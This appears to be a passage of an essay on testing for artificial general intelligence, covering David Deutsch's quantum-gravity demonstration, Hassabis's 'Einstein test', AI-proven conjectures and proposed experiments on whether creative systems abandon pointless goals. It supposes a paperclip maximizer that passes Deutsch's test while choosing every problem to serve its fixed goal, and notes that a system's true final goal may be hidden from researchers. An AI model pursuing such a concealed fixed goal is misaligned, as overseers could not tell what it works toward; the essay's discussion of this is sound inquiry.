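Deutsch doesn't think anyone can test for general intelligence by setting an objective and checking whether a program meets it, but he has accepted one possible demonstration. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that on 24 September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to Deutsch that a language model might solve quantum gravity within a few years. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* adds that the model would also explain why it picked that problem and how it found the solution. Deutsch said this would convince him. He cares about the reasons for picking the problem because he thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

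The maximizer could pass this test. It might study quantum gravity because a better theory could lead to better factories, and it could give a truthful and interesting account of its choice. This would show that it can create explanations and find its own problems, but it would have chosen every problem to help it make more paperclips.

Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test" of whether an AI with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. In June, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that current models probably couldn't. Hassabis doesn't seem to expect such limits to last long. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he now expects AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he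 gave earlier in 2026.

Mint also mentions that AI can already prove abstract mathematical conjectures. This is good evidence against the view that machines can only repeat what people have written, because an open conjecture has no known proof to repeat. Deutsch remarked in the dialogue that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before, but it does so by following a procedure that people already know will give the answer. A conjecture stays open because nobody has found such a procedure. Anyone who still thinks machines can't be creative has to explain why finding these proofs doesn't count as creativity.

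The proofs provide less evidence about goals. People have already posed the conjectures, and by choosing which ones to give a machine, they decide what is worth proving. A machine could become the world's best mathematician by proving such conjectures without ever having the chance to choose its own problems. Its success would be evidence of creativity in finding means, but we still wouldn't know whether it could judge which goals are worth pursuing. The ARC-AGI-3 games have the same limitation.

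To test whether creative minds improve their goals, researchers could try to train systems of increasing creative ability to have pointless final goals, such as making paperclips or stacking stones, and then give them time and encouragement to reflect. If the more creative systems gave up their goals more often and tended to settle on similar and better ones, this would support Deutsch and Totschnig. If they kept their goals or swapped one pointless goal for another, it would support Bostrom. Researchers could also test Deutsch's claim about obsession by giving unforeseen problems to systems with one goal and to otherwise similar systems with many.

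The results would be hard to interpret. Researchers would have to know a system's final goal, which they can't determine from the training reward. Most current systems also learn from human writing, which contains many stories about people who give up an empty ambition for something better, so a system might renounce paperclips only because it had learned that pattern.
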